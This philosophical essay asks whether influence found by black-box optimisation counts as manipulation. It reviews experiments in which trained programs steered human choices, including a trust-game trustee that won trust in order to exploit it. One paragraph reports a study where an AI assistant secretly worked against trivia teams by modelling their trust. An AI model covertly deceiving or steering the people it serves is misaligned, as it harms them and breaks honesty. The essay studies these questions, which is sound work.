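# Can influence count as manipulation when nobody understands why it works?

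## The question and the terms it needs

Manipulation is a form of influence over what people believe, feel or choose. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and from coercion, which uses force or threats, but they disagree about what else defines it. In the familiar examples, the manipulator has at least a rough idea of how the method works. Someone who makes a friend feel guilty to get a favor, for instance, is counting on the guilt. But software that tests large numbers of messages on real people often finds wordings, layouts and reward schedules that change what people do, even though nobody, including the people who run the software, can explain the mental process involved. Whether such influence can be manipulation is an open question, and so is whether the ignorance is itself a reason to object.

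An invented example makes both questions easier to handle. A charity wants more visitors to its website to sign up as donors. Its staff list the parts of the sign-up page that may vary (the headline, the picture, the colour and wording of the button, the layout of the terms) and give the list to an optimiser, a program that searches for whatever scores best on a chosen measure. The program assembles thousands of versions and shows them to visitors. The old page brought 40 sign-ups per 1,000 visitors and the winner brings 52. No sentence on the winning page is false. The staff can list every difference between the two pages, but they cannot say why the new one does better. Here are three possible explanations, all hidden from them:

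- (a) The terms became easier to understand. Some readers used to leave because they could not tell what they were committing themselves to; now they can tell, and they decide to give.
- (b) Some readers take a monthly gift for a single one. Something in the layout leads the eye past the word "monthly", and the extra sign-ups come from people who think they are paying once.
- (c) A visual feature raises clicks whatever the text says. It would do the same on a page for parking permits.

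All three versions have the same page, program and number of sign-ups. They differ only in the psychological mechanism, which is the process by which seeing or hearing something changes a person's beliefs, feelings or choices. The charity is the operator because it sets the goal and uses what the program finds, and the visitors are the targets.

The example is close to real practice. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020) describes a search program that produced a sign-up form full of neon colours and heavy text. The form converted 45% better than the designers' elegant version, and Miikkulainen concluded that much of what influences visitors remains unknown.

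### Selecting on effect alone

Black-box optimisation means searching for whatever scores best on a measured outcome, without a theory of why it scores well. Its simplest building block is the A/B test, in which the charity's server sends each visitor at random to the old page or the new one, counts the sign-ups in each group and compares the rates. Random assignment balances everything else that might affect giving, such as income or the day's news, across the two groups. This leaves only the change to the page and random noise to explain the difference, as *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains.

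Suppose 10,000 visitors see each page, and 400 sign up on the old one and 520 on the new. The estimated effect is

P(sign-up | new page) − P(sign-up | old page) = 0.052 − 0.040 = 0.012,

or 12 extra sign-ups per 1,000 visitors. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a difference, is about 0.003. The result therefore lies some four standard errors from zero, and two equally good pages would produce a gap that large about once in 20,000 tests. With only 1,000 visitors per page, the same gap would turn up by luck about one time in five.

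This arithmetic doesn't measure what happens in the reader's mind. The counts would be 400 and 520 whether the page made the terms clearer, led people to misread the commitment or had an eye-catching button. The test establishes that the page caused the rise, but not how. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), which describes testing at LinkedIn, says that the platform supplies the "what" and experimenters must find the "why" on their own. A designer may begin with a theory, such as that plainer terms will reassure people. A good result then confirms that the page works and gives the theory some support, but a page laid out to look plainer might also be one that more people misread.

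An A/B test needs two pages that somebody has already made. To search among thousands, the charity needs a way to generate candidates, and *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes one. A designer lists the elements of a page and their permitted values. In one example, 13 elements with two to four values each gave 1.1 million combinations. The program starts with pages that differ from the current one in a single element. It shows each candidate to only about 2,000 visitors and discards the worse half. It then makes new candidates by recombining the remaining pages and changing an element here and there at random, and repeats the cycle. A page's score depends only on whether its visitors convert, which for the charity means signing up. Such a search can find that a button should be green, but only if it is transparent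 and the header is in small type, a combination that few designers would think to try. Because the winner is picked from so many candidates, its score is partly due to luck, so a careful operator then runs a fresh A/B test on it. The charity's figures of 40 and 52 come from such a test.

A bandit algorithm does its testing while the page is already in use. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each arriving reader. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not, and the algorithm gets no information about how that reader would have responded to another headline. It must therefore divide its traffic between exploring (trying headlines whose payoff is uncertain) and exploiting (showing the best one so far). A simple rule for the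 charity would send nine visitors in ten to the page with the highest average and the tenth to a page chosen at random. After each visit the program updates the average for the page it showed:

new average = old average + (r − old average) / n,

where r is 1 for a sign-up and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of visitors who have seen that page, including the latest. If 40 of the first 1,000 visitors signed up and the next one does too, the average moves from 0.0400 to about 0.0410. Pages with rising averages get more visitors. The rule takes in counts and sign-ups, and has no place for a reason.

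Reinforcement learning extends the method to sequences of actions. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a learner that isn't told which actions to take and must discover by trial which ones yield the most reward. In the cases they find most interesting, an action also affects the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. Suppose the charity's program chooses the page, then the thank-you message, then the number of weeks before the next appeal, and its reward is the total a donor gives in a year. Training makes the choices that led to good years more likely, including choices that brought in nothing at the time. The program may learn to send a warm thank-you note in January because it makes an appeal in March harder to refuse, even if nobody at the charity ever notices the connection. Companies already train language models on similar rewards. *Improving Generative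 Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used click-through rates to train a model that writes ads, and that clicks per view rose by 6.7% over a model that imitated curated ads.

### The machine and the reader

Writers on AI often call a system opaque when people cannot understand how it works. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a neural network learns. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, reports Boge's finer distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. Both papers deal with opacity in the machine, while the charity's problem concerns the people looking at the page.

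Either can occur without the other. The bandit rule above is one line of arithmetic that anyone can check by hand, but nobody knows why readers respond to the winning page as they do. In the opposite case, a large neural network writes an appeal saying that a donor will double all gifts until midnight. Nobody can trace how the network arrived at the sentence, but most people could explain why it makes readers hurry.

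Methods for explaining machine-learning models therefore provide only part of the explanation. Such a method might show that the layout of the terms accounts for most of the predicted gain, but that result would be consistent with readers either understanding the terms better or misreading them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports Sullivan's argument that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, rather than by complexity itself. The charity lacks evidence about its readers, and inspecting the code will not provide it.

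### Who is ignorant, and of how much

"Nobody knows why it works" can describe several situations. Sometimes the operator knows why the influence works and the target does not. For example, a surgeon may tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that people tend to choose the operation less often when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. In other cases the operator does not know, but an outside expert does. If a hospital's optimiser settled on the same wording, the hospital might employ nobody who had heard of this framing effect, though a psychologist could name it. The target may also know what the operator does not. If the page worked by making the terms clearer, some donors could perhaps say so, but the charity has never asked them.

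Unexplained influence, in the strict sense, is influence known to work through a psychological mechanism that nobody can yet state, including the target, the operator and any scientist the operator could consult. The distinction matters for blame because an operator who could find out why the influence works by phoning ten donors has less of an excuse than one whom no existing research could help.

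Ignorance also comes in degrees. At first the charity knows only that the new page gets more sign-ups. It may then find out which element produces the gain, or for which visitors, and later some of the steps between seeing the page and signing up. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) studies such steps using causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that treats a mechanism as a process running from a change to an outcome through intermediate variables. The technique splits the total effect into a part that passes through a measured intermediate step and a part that does not. In the paper's example, a better recommendation module on a shopping site raises sales directly but also leads people to search less, which lowers sales. The two effects can cancel out in the total.

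The charity could measure whether visitors open the full terms. Suppose the analysis attributed 5 of the 12 extra sign-ups to that step. The other 7 would count as a "direct" effect, which means only that the effect did not pass through the one step the charity measured. Even the 5 would be ambiguous, because a visitor can open the terms and still misunderstand them. In most real cases, some possible mechanisms have been ruled out and others have not.

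### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The page in the charity example is not coercive, because it threatens nothing and a visitor can close it without penalty. Clearer terms bring the page close to rational persuasion. The misread gift and the eye-catching feature are further from it, but that alone does not make either of them manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses whether every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion counts as manipulation. If it did, and if manipulation were always wrong, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate influence, a conclusion few people are likely to accept, according to the entry.

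The entry separates two easily confused questions. The identification question asks which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question asks whether manipulation is always wrong, and why it is wrong when it is. Answering one does not settle the other. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where a bomb is hidden seems to manipulate the prisoner, and seems justified in doing so. A charity that exposes the public to an influence it does not understand might be acting carelessly even if the influence is not manipulation.

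Unexplained influence makes the identification question harder. Nudges are changes in how a choice is presented that alter behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that careful discussions of nudges often depend on the psychological mechanism at work, and that there is no consensus on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Without knowing which of the three explanations for the charity's page is true, people might be unable to apply a definition of manipulation even if they agreed on one, and learning the explanation might not bring them to agree.

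Specialists have not resolved that second disagreement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", and contrast it with honest, rational argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. They add that the distinction is contentious in practice, with researchers disagreeing about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Their definition refers to the target's understanding and leaves open how to treat cases where the operator doesn't understand the influence either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that there is no consensus definition.

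The main rival views, most of them set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are these:

- Intention views hold that manipulation requires a certain aim in the influencer, such as leading the target astray.
- Bypassing views hold that manipulation changes behaviour without engaging the target's capacity to deliberate.
- Trickery views hold that it induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear, and Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" widens this to mistakes in general, including choices made against one's own better judgement.
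- Reason-tracking views hold that manipulation interferes with how well the target responds to reasons, or fails to track those reasons, even while the target goes on deliberating.
- Pressure views hold that making refusal costly, to a degree short of coercion, is enough for manipulation.
- The hidden-influence view of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum holds that manipulation is influence of which the target is not aware and could not easily become aware.
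- Robert Goodin's test asks whether an interference is deceptive and whether it runs against the presumed will of the people subject to it.
- The indifference view, which comes from Michael Klenk, holds that manipulation is purposeful influence by someone or something that does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the target.
- Cluster views, such as those of Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions covers every case, and that an influence is more or less manipulative according to how many typical features it has and how strongly.

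## Experiments that found an influence before anyone could explain it

The charity's page is invented, but researchers have produced real influences of the same kind. Their experiments showed that something changed people's choices before anyone could explain why, and some of these effects are still only partly explained or not explained at all. In some cases a program found the influence through training. In another, people wrote the messages and a very large trial showed which worked best. How much the experimenters knew at the time, and how much anyone has learned since, varies a good deal.

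### Equal rewards, unequal choices

People who set out to influence choices usually rely on general psychological principles, such as that first impressions stick. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice would do better. In the task, a person chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Each option carries exactly 25 rewards over the 100 trials. The experimenter wants the person to favour one option and controls only the timing of the rewards. If the rewards fell at random, people should on average split their choices evenly.

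Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to steer people in this task without using any psychological principle. They began with the choices of 484 people, which Dan and Loewenstein had published, and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. A network of this type carries a summary of earlier events forward from one step to the next. After each trial it takes in what the person chose and whether the choice paid, updates its summary, and outputs a probability for each option on the next trial. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

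L = − Σ log π(a),

where the sum runs over every choice by every person, and π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made. A choice that the network had rated at 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one that it had rated at 20% adds 1.61. The result is a model of how people choose in this task, with no term for what they believe or feel.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer the choice model. Before each trial, the program assigned a reward to the left option, the right option, both or neither, and it scored a point whenever the model chose the favoured option. A fixed rule gave each option 25 rewards in total. The researchers needed a model of people because training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on live volunteers.

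Finally, 157 new people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played against the finished program. They earned one cent per reward on top of a 40-cent fee. During the game, the choice model summarised each person's history for the steering program, which adapted the schedule to that person. People chose the favoured option 70% of the time. The program had reached 76.4% against the choice model itself.

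The strategy was specific to human choosers. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering program on simulated Q-learners, which keep an updated value for each option, much as the charity's bandit rule does. That program reached 73.4% against Q-learners. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers swapped the programs. The one trained on human data reached only 55.2% against a Q-learner, and the one trained on Q-learners reached 58.1% against the model of people.

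To find out what the program was doing, the researchers ran it against the choice model and inspected the simulated games. Several tactics were visible:

- The program often began with a run of rewards on the favoured option. Once the model had settled on that option, the program assigned rewards to the other one, where they went uncollected.
- After the opening run it rewarded the favoured option only now and then. This saved rewards for later and hardly changed the model's preference.
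- When the model tried the other option, the program briefly made rewards on the favoured one more frequent.
- Some simulated players tended to return to the favoured option straight after an unrewarded try of the other. The program placed a reward on the other option for exactly that next trial, when the player was unlikely to collect it.

This describes the schedule well and shows that people mostly missed the rewards on the other option. It does less to explain why a person who has found one option good stays with it when its rewards become less frequent. Dezfouli and colleagues left the relation between these tactics and known cognitive biases to future research.

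### The same method in two other tasks

In the second experiment, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common "go" signal, which made up 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw a rare "no-go" signal. The program could change only the order of the signals, and this time it received no information about the individual player. The researchers fitted the choice model to 770 people who had seen the no-go signals at random points, then tested the program's order on 139 others. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 with a random order. The program moved no-go signals towards the end of the session, where people in the original data made more mistakes, but kept them spread out, since clustering them might have made people more alert. Tiredness, boredom and a growing habit of pressing could each explain why people made more mistakes later in the session.

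The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and may send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People played the investor and the program played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the program to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. They trained another to make the two players' final earnings equal and tested it on 155. The first version earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments, and the second left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings.

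The earnings-maximiser made generous repayments early, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Most people would recognise this as winning someone's trust in order to exploit it. Nobody had programmed in this strategy, but anyone who looked at the repayments could explain why they worked. A search that uses no theory may therefore produce an influence that people can already explain, in which case the operator's ignorance lasts only until someone examines its behaviour. The equaliser also repaid generously at first to raise investment, but it used the larger investments to even out the earnings. For example, when an investor sent 10 units, the equaliser returned around 30% of the resulting 30, which left each player with roughly 20.

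### Later attempts to explain the steering

Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Nudging*, read the two-option result as partly an example of the primacy effect, the tendency of first impressions to stick. They cite an earlier experiment in which people chose repeatedly between a safe and a risky option. Among those who tried the risky option first, people who won went on to choose it 47% of the time, and people who lost chose it 31%. Primacy fits the opening run of rewards well, but it doesn't explain the tactic used on players who switched back after a failed try, which depends on a habit that shows up throughout the game. Schmauder and colleagues also stress that the program did not assume primacy in everyone and used different strategies on different people.

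A later entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition started from a psychological idea instead. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem hypothesised that people are drawn to regularity even when it brings them nothing extra. Their algorithm rewarded the favoured option in an easy-to-follow, slowly changing pattern, and disrupted the pattern when a person switched away. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, the competition tested all the entries on 3,521 people, and this one won with 69.8% of choices going to the favoured option. The trained program had achieved almost the same figure, 70%, with a different group of people. The idea came from colleagues who tried earlier versions and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The result supported the hypothesis, but the team leaves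 to future work whether predictability, a feeling of control, ordinary reinforcement or something else produces the effect.

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 abstract by George, Iyer and colleagues listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a more mathematical account of the two-option and go/no-go tasks. The researchers replaced the opaque choice model with a network of four internal units, small enough to plot how its state moves. If a person keeps choosing one option and getting no reward, the network's preference shifts after each trial until it reaches a value that another such trial would leave unchanged. Mathematicians call this value a fixed point, and an attractor if nearby states move towards it. George and colleagues report that in the two-option task the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under steering.

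If these figures are log-odds of choosing the unrewarded option, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. After a run of failures, people would ordinarily lean slightly towards the other option, while steered people would still favour the one that had stopped being rewarded. George and colleagues conclude that the program reshapes the whole pattern of responses rather than working trial by trial. This is compatible with the tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues described, since those are the program's moves and the fixed points describe their cumulative effect on the player.

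The account also gives some idea of who is susceptible. The position of a person's fixed point before steering correlated with the later effect (r = −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had initially been nearly indifferent between the options. But a large shift in the model can accompany a small change in behaviour. In the go/no-go task, one attractor moved from −2.81 to +1.32, while the steering in Dezfouli and colleagues' version had led people to make only about two extra errors in 350 trials.

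George and colleagues call their account mechanistic. It is mechanistic for the fitted network, but it leaves open why a person behaves as they do. Someone might stay with an option that no longer gives rewards because they think it is due for a win, because they have formed a habit, or because they are no longer attending. Any of these could produce the same fixed point, just as all three explanations in the charity example led to 52 sign-ups. In 2020, researchers had an effect and could see some of the tactics involved. By 2026, they also had a compact description of the effect and some ability to predict who is vulnerable, but its psychology remains unsettled.

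The 2026 paper *Learning to Lie* makes a related comparison in a setting closer to ordinary work. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant used a model of how the players' trust in it changed. One version of the model came from the research literature and another from data, and the assistant was able to harm the teams' decisions with either one.

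### Image changes that look like noise

An algorithm can make an image classifier label a photograph of a vase as a cat. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the classifier's output, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability of "cat". The picture still looks like a vase. Researchers call the added pattern an adversarial perturbation, and for years most of them assumed that it had no effect on people beyond a little visual noise.

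An earlier dispute shows how easily researchers can overstate such an effect. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often pick the label a machine had given to a strange image. In two versions of one experiment, 88% and 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that a participant who matched the machine on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% expected from random guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half the images. Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments in which the alternatives to the machine's label were either chosen at random or chosen to suit the image's visible features. For example, the suitable alternatives for an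 image with a fluorescent orange curve, which a network had labelled "volcano", were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% with suitable ones, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. People seemed to be making sensible guesses from colours and shapes.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) studied faint changes to ordinary photographs. In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a perturbed image and chose between its true class and the class that the perturbation favoured. For the control images, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its overall strength but largely removed its effect on neural networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation was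 the right way up. But the changes, at up to 32 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, may have been large enough to simply cover important parts of the picture.

Three further experiments used changes of 2 to 16 steps, with no time limit. In each trial, people saw two versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions came from the same photograph, so its original content could not explain their choice.

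| Experiment | The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One perturbed to look more like its true class to a network, one to look less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | One perturbed towards another class, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | One perturbed towards another class, one towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

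The designs compensate for one another's weaknesses. In experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The flipped control in experiment 3 makes that explanation less likely because it has the same overall statistics. In experiment 4, people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on which class the researchers asked about, so they were not just choosing the clearer or more distorted picture.

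The effect is reliable but very small. With the faintest perturbations in experiment 4, people chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, while a network not used to create the images did so on 85.3%. When people had to classify a single image, they made few mistakes even with the strongest of these perturbations. The bias appears when they must choose and have almost no other basis for the choice. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a similar method could change an impression that matters more, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

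Google DeepMind (2024) reported that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The researchers had used the networks to predict the direction of the bias without first identifying a visual feature that would cause it. They looked for one afterwards by comparing perturbations from two types of network, one that builds up an image from small neighbouring regions and one that can relate distant parts of it directly. In a test with 396 people, participants preferred the images from the second type, whose perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. The strength of those edges correlated weakly (0.16) with people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This helps to identify what in the picture has an effect, but how it makes one vase seem more cat-like than another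 is still unknown.

### Advisers who back the underdog

Schmauder and colleagues also describe a game in which a client bets on football matches and can follow one of two advisers. Only the advisers know the odds. If the first adviser honestly recommends the favourite every time, the second gives the client no reason to switch by doing the same, so it recommends the underdog and waits for an upset. Suppose favourites win 70% of matches. The chance that an underdog wins at least one of the next three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. When that happens, the dishonest adviser is right about that match and the honest one is wrong.

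Schmauder and colleagues report experiments by Kurvers and others in which advisers who sometimes misreported the odds attracted more human clients than honest ones did. People who played the adviser soon learned the tactic. Algorithmic advisers learned it too, but their clients were simulated, so the evidence that the tactic works on people comes from separate experiments.

The likely mechanism here was already known. Outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey described in 1988, is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result was due to luck. A company that rewarded its advice system for keeping clients could exploit this bias without any dishonest intention, and without anyone on its staff having heard of it. The company might also take its growing number of clients as proof that the advice was good. Schmauder and colleagues argue that this inference would be reasonable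 with a single adviser, because clients would stay only if the recommendations helped them. When advisers compete, client growth is no longer reliable evidence of good advice, and someone who looked only at client numbers would not notice this.

### A vaccine reminder that nobody expected to win

In the autumn of 2020, behavioural scientists tested text messages reminding Walmart pharmacy patients to get a flu shot. They randomly assigned 689,693 patients to one of 22 reminders or to no message (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022, *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*). *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) explains that the organisers invited about 100 scientists to propose ideas, received more than 30 designs and selected nine, partly for their expected effect. Each team had a hypothesis, so the choice of messages was far from black-box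 optimisation. One text told a joke about the flu, another said that more Americans than ever were getting the shot, and another asked patients to commit themselves by replying.

All the reminders helped, by 2.0 percentage points on average. The most effective was a pair of plain texts. The first said that it was flu season and that patients could get a shot at Walmart, and the second, sent 72 hours later, read "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart." Milkman and colleagues had asked experts and lay people to forecast how well each reminder would do, and neither group picked this one as the best. So the experts could give a reason for each message but couldn't predict which would work best.

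The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, a summary of the trial, reports that 29.4% of patients who received no message got a flu shot at Walmart. The winning texts raised that rate by 2.9 percentage points, or 2.7 after correcting for the role of luck in coming first among 22 interventions. So out of 1,000 patients who received those texts, roughly 294 would have had the shot anyway and 27 more had it because of the texts. The texts' effect on vaccination needs explaining only in those 27 people, and the trial data don't show who they were.

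After seeing the result, the researchers offered three explanations. People value things more when they feel they already own them, the wording may imply that the pharmacy recommends the shot, and it may suggest that getting one will be quick. A companion trial with 47,306 patients, *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated*, found that its best message also told people that a shot was reserved for them. A later trial with more than 3.66 million pharmacy patients, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, found no measurable benefit from adding a free ride to reminders that described the vaccine as recommended and waiting.

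Follow-up experiments have since explained part of the effect. Duckworth and Milkman report that the "waiting for you" wording worked partly because it gave people a sense of exclusivity. This slightly complicates the most benign of these cases. The texts encouraged people to get a flu shot, which was available and probably good for them, and which many had already meant to get. But if the pharmacy had enough doses for everyone and had set none aside, anyone who felt that a particular dose was being kept for them was mistaken.

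## The view that manipulation needs an intention

The flu-shot texts may have led some patients to think that the pharmacy was keeping a dose for them. People who hold an intention view believe that an influencer manipulates only by pursuing a certain aim. They consider an effect nobody aimed at to be an accident, even if it suits the person who caused it. For them, whether the texts were manipulative depends largely on whether anyone meant to give patients that impression.

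The view that manipulation needs an intention is appealing because it fits cases where an influence has no aim behind it. A storm can frighten a traveller into cancelling a safe trip, but it doesn't manipulate the traveller. People can also influence one another by accident. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months after leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees someone who looks very like that partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his judgement, but has not manipulated him.

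Sometimes only the speaker's aim separates manipulation from innocent talk. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions someone who tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep the friend from flying. A nervous person who had been reading the news might use the same words and cause the same fear without manipulating anyone.

A charge of manipulation also seems to need someone who can answer it. People who accuse someone of manipulation usually want the accused to stop, apologise or offer a justification, and a storm cannot respond in any of these ways. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), give the example of Iago, who plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Once the plot is discovered, people can follow Iago's reasoning and know roughly how to judge him. With a recommender system, they write, it is hard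 to say who did the manipulating, or even whether the question makes sense.

These arguments suggest that manipulation must have an aim, but they don't settle what that aim must be. The charity has an aim, since it uses its page to get more sign-ups, but most intention views require something more specific.

### Aiming at a fault in the target

Claudia Mills (1995) and Robert Noggle (1996) both hold that a manipulator tries to induce a faulty state of mind. According to Mills, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators offer reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it centers on something of little relevance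 to the choice.

Under both definitions, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standards. This has the advantage of separating manipulation from honest mistakes. An astrologer who sincerely warns a client against a wedding date is mistaken, while one who gives the same warning but thinks astrology is nonsense is manipulating the client.

Now suppose the charity's director tells the staff to raise sign-ups by whatever works. The director has no opinion on whether the winning page gives readers bad reasons, because nobody knows what reasons it gives them. The charity therefore lacks the knowledge that Mills requires. It also isn't making the attempt that Noggle requires, since the director would be just as pleased with 12 extra sign-ups from people who fully understood the terms.

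Yet Mills also writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which closely fits the charity's search. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, finds a tension here, because someone who cares only whether a reason works will offer a good reason when a good one works better. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, Green, who really cares only about global warming. Green cannot win on that issue, so she asks polling experts which policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, and after the election pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks that Green manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were correct and the voters supported them for good reasons.

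The example is not decisive, because voters presumably also misjudged what Green would do in office, and Noggle could treat that belief as the fault. This reply is harder to make to Gorin's other case. Someone gives a friend two months of honest advice and sound arguments so that the friend will trust them enough to believe an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. The friend had good reason to trust the adviser during those months.

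Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If "deliberately" means that the influencer must want the process not to track reasons, the charity isn't manipulating anyone. If it means only that the influencer knowingly chose a process that takes no account of reasons, the charity is manipulating people, because its staff chose to rank pages by sign-ups alone. But on that second reading, the charity manipulates people even when the new page works by making the terms clearer, since the search would have kept a misleading page if one had scored higher. The definition is then more about a lack of care than about an aim.

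Massimo Renzo (2025) gives a more demanding account, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The account would therefore cover a charity that used groundless guilt to get a donation that the donor had good reason to make anyway. But the manipulator must aim to make people fall short, and a director who wants sign-ups by whatever means work need not have that aim.

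### Intending a means one cannot describe

Perhaps these accounts are too lenient on the charity. The director intended to use whatever worked. If a misreading of the terms worked, it might seem to follow that the director intended the misreading.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained in *Intention* (1957) why this does not follow. In her example, a man pumping water moves his arm, fills a house's water tank and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisons the people inside. Anscombe treats these as descriptions of a single action, which can be intentional under some of them and not under others. If the man doesn't know about the contamination, he fills the tank intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally. One sign of this is that if someone asked him "Why are you poisoning them?", he would say he didn't know he was.

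The charity's action can also be described in several ways. The staff intentionally run a search, show visitors the winning page and raise the number of sign-ups. If the page works because visitors misread it, the staff also cause people to mistake a monthly gift for a single one, but not intentionally, because they don't know they are doing it.

Still, people can intend means that they can't describe in detail. Someone who raises an arm intends to move it without knowing which nerves are involved. A thief who tries one combination after another on a safe intends to use the correct number, whatever it turns out to be. In the same way, the charity can intend to bring about whatever change in its readers leads them to sign up. That is a real intention, but it doesn't include the reference to a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason that Mills, Noggle and Renzo require.

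The answer would change if the director said, "Inform them or fool them, whichever brings in more." The director still does not know which will happen, but fooling people is now part of the plan. Similarly, someone who hires an agent to make a rival withdraw "by persuasion or by threats" can hardly disown the agent's threats. An intention view can therefore cover some operators who do not know how their influence works, provided that they have considered a faulty means and are willing to use it. The case is less clear when a director suspects that the page might fool people but would rather not think about it, since this is closer to recklessness than to a plan.

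### Concealed aims

Radim Belohrad (2019) and Gregory Whitfield (2020) link manipulation to hidden intentions. Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield holds that a manipulator intentionally tries to make someone want or do something other than what the manipulator believes that person already wants, using methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. Both accounts fit Iago and help explain Gorin's cases, in which the candidate and the adviser offer good reasons while hiding their aims.

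For these accounts, it doesn't matter whether anyone knows the mechanism. The charity's page openly asks for donations in the charity's name, so Belohrad and Whitfield would have trouble calling it manipulative, even if some readers misread the terms. If the charity instead ran a personality quiz whose only real purpose was to recruit donors, it would be concealing its aim. By Belohrad's standard it would then be manipulating people, whether the staff took their method from a psychology textbook or from a search that nobody can explain. A hidden aim is also different from a hidden influence, since a target may not notice the influence even when the aim is obvious.

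However, an optimiser can make an aim easier to hide. An operator who secretly hopes that readers will misread the terms can use a program to find a page that has this effect, then truthfully say that nobody designed the page to mislead. Whitfield's definition would cover this operator, but not one who has no such hope.

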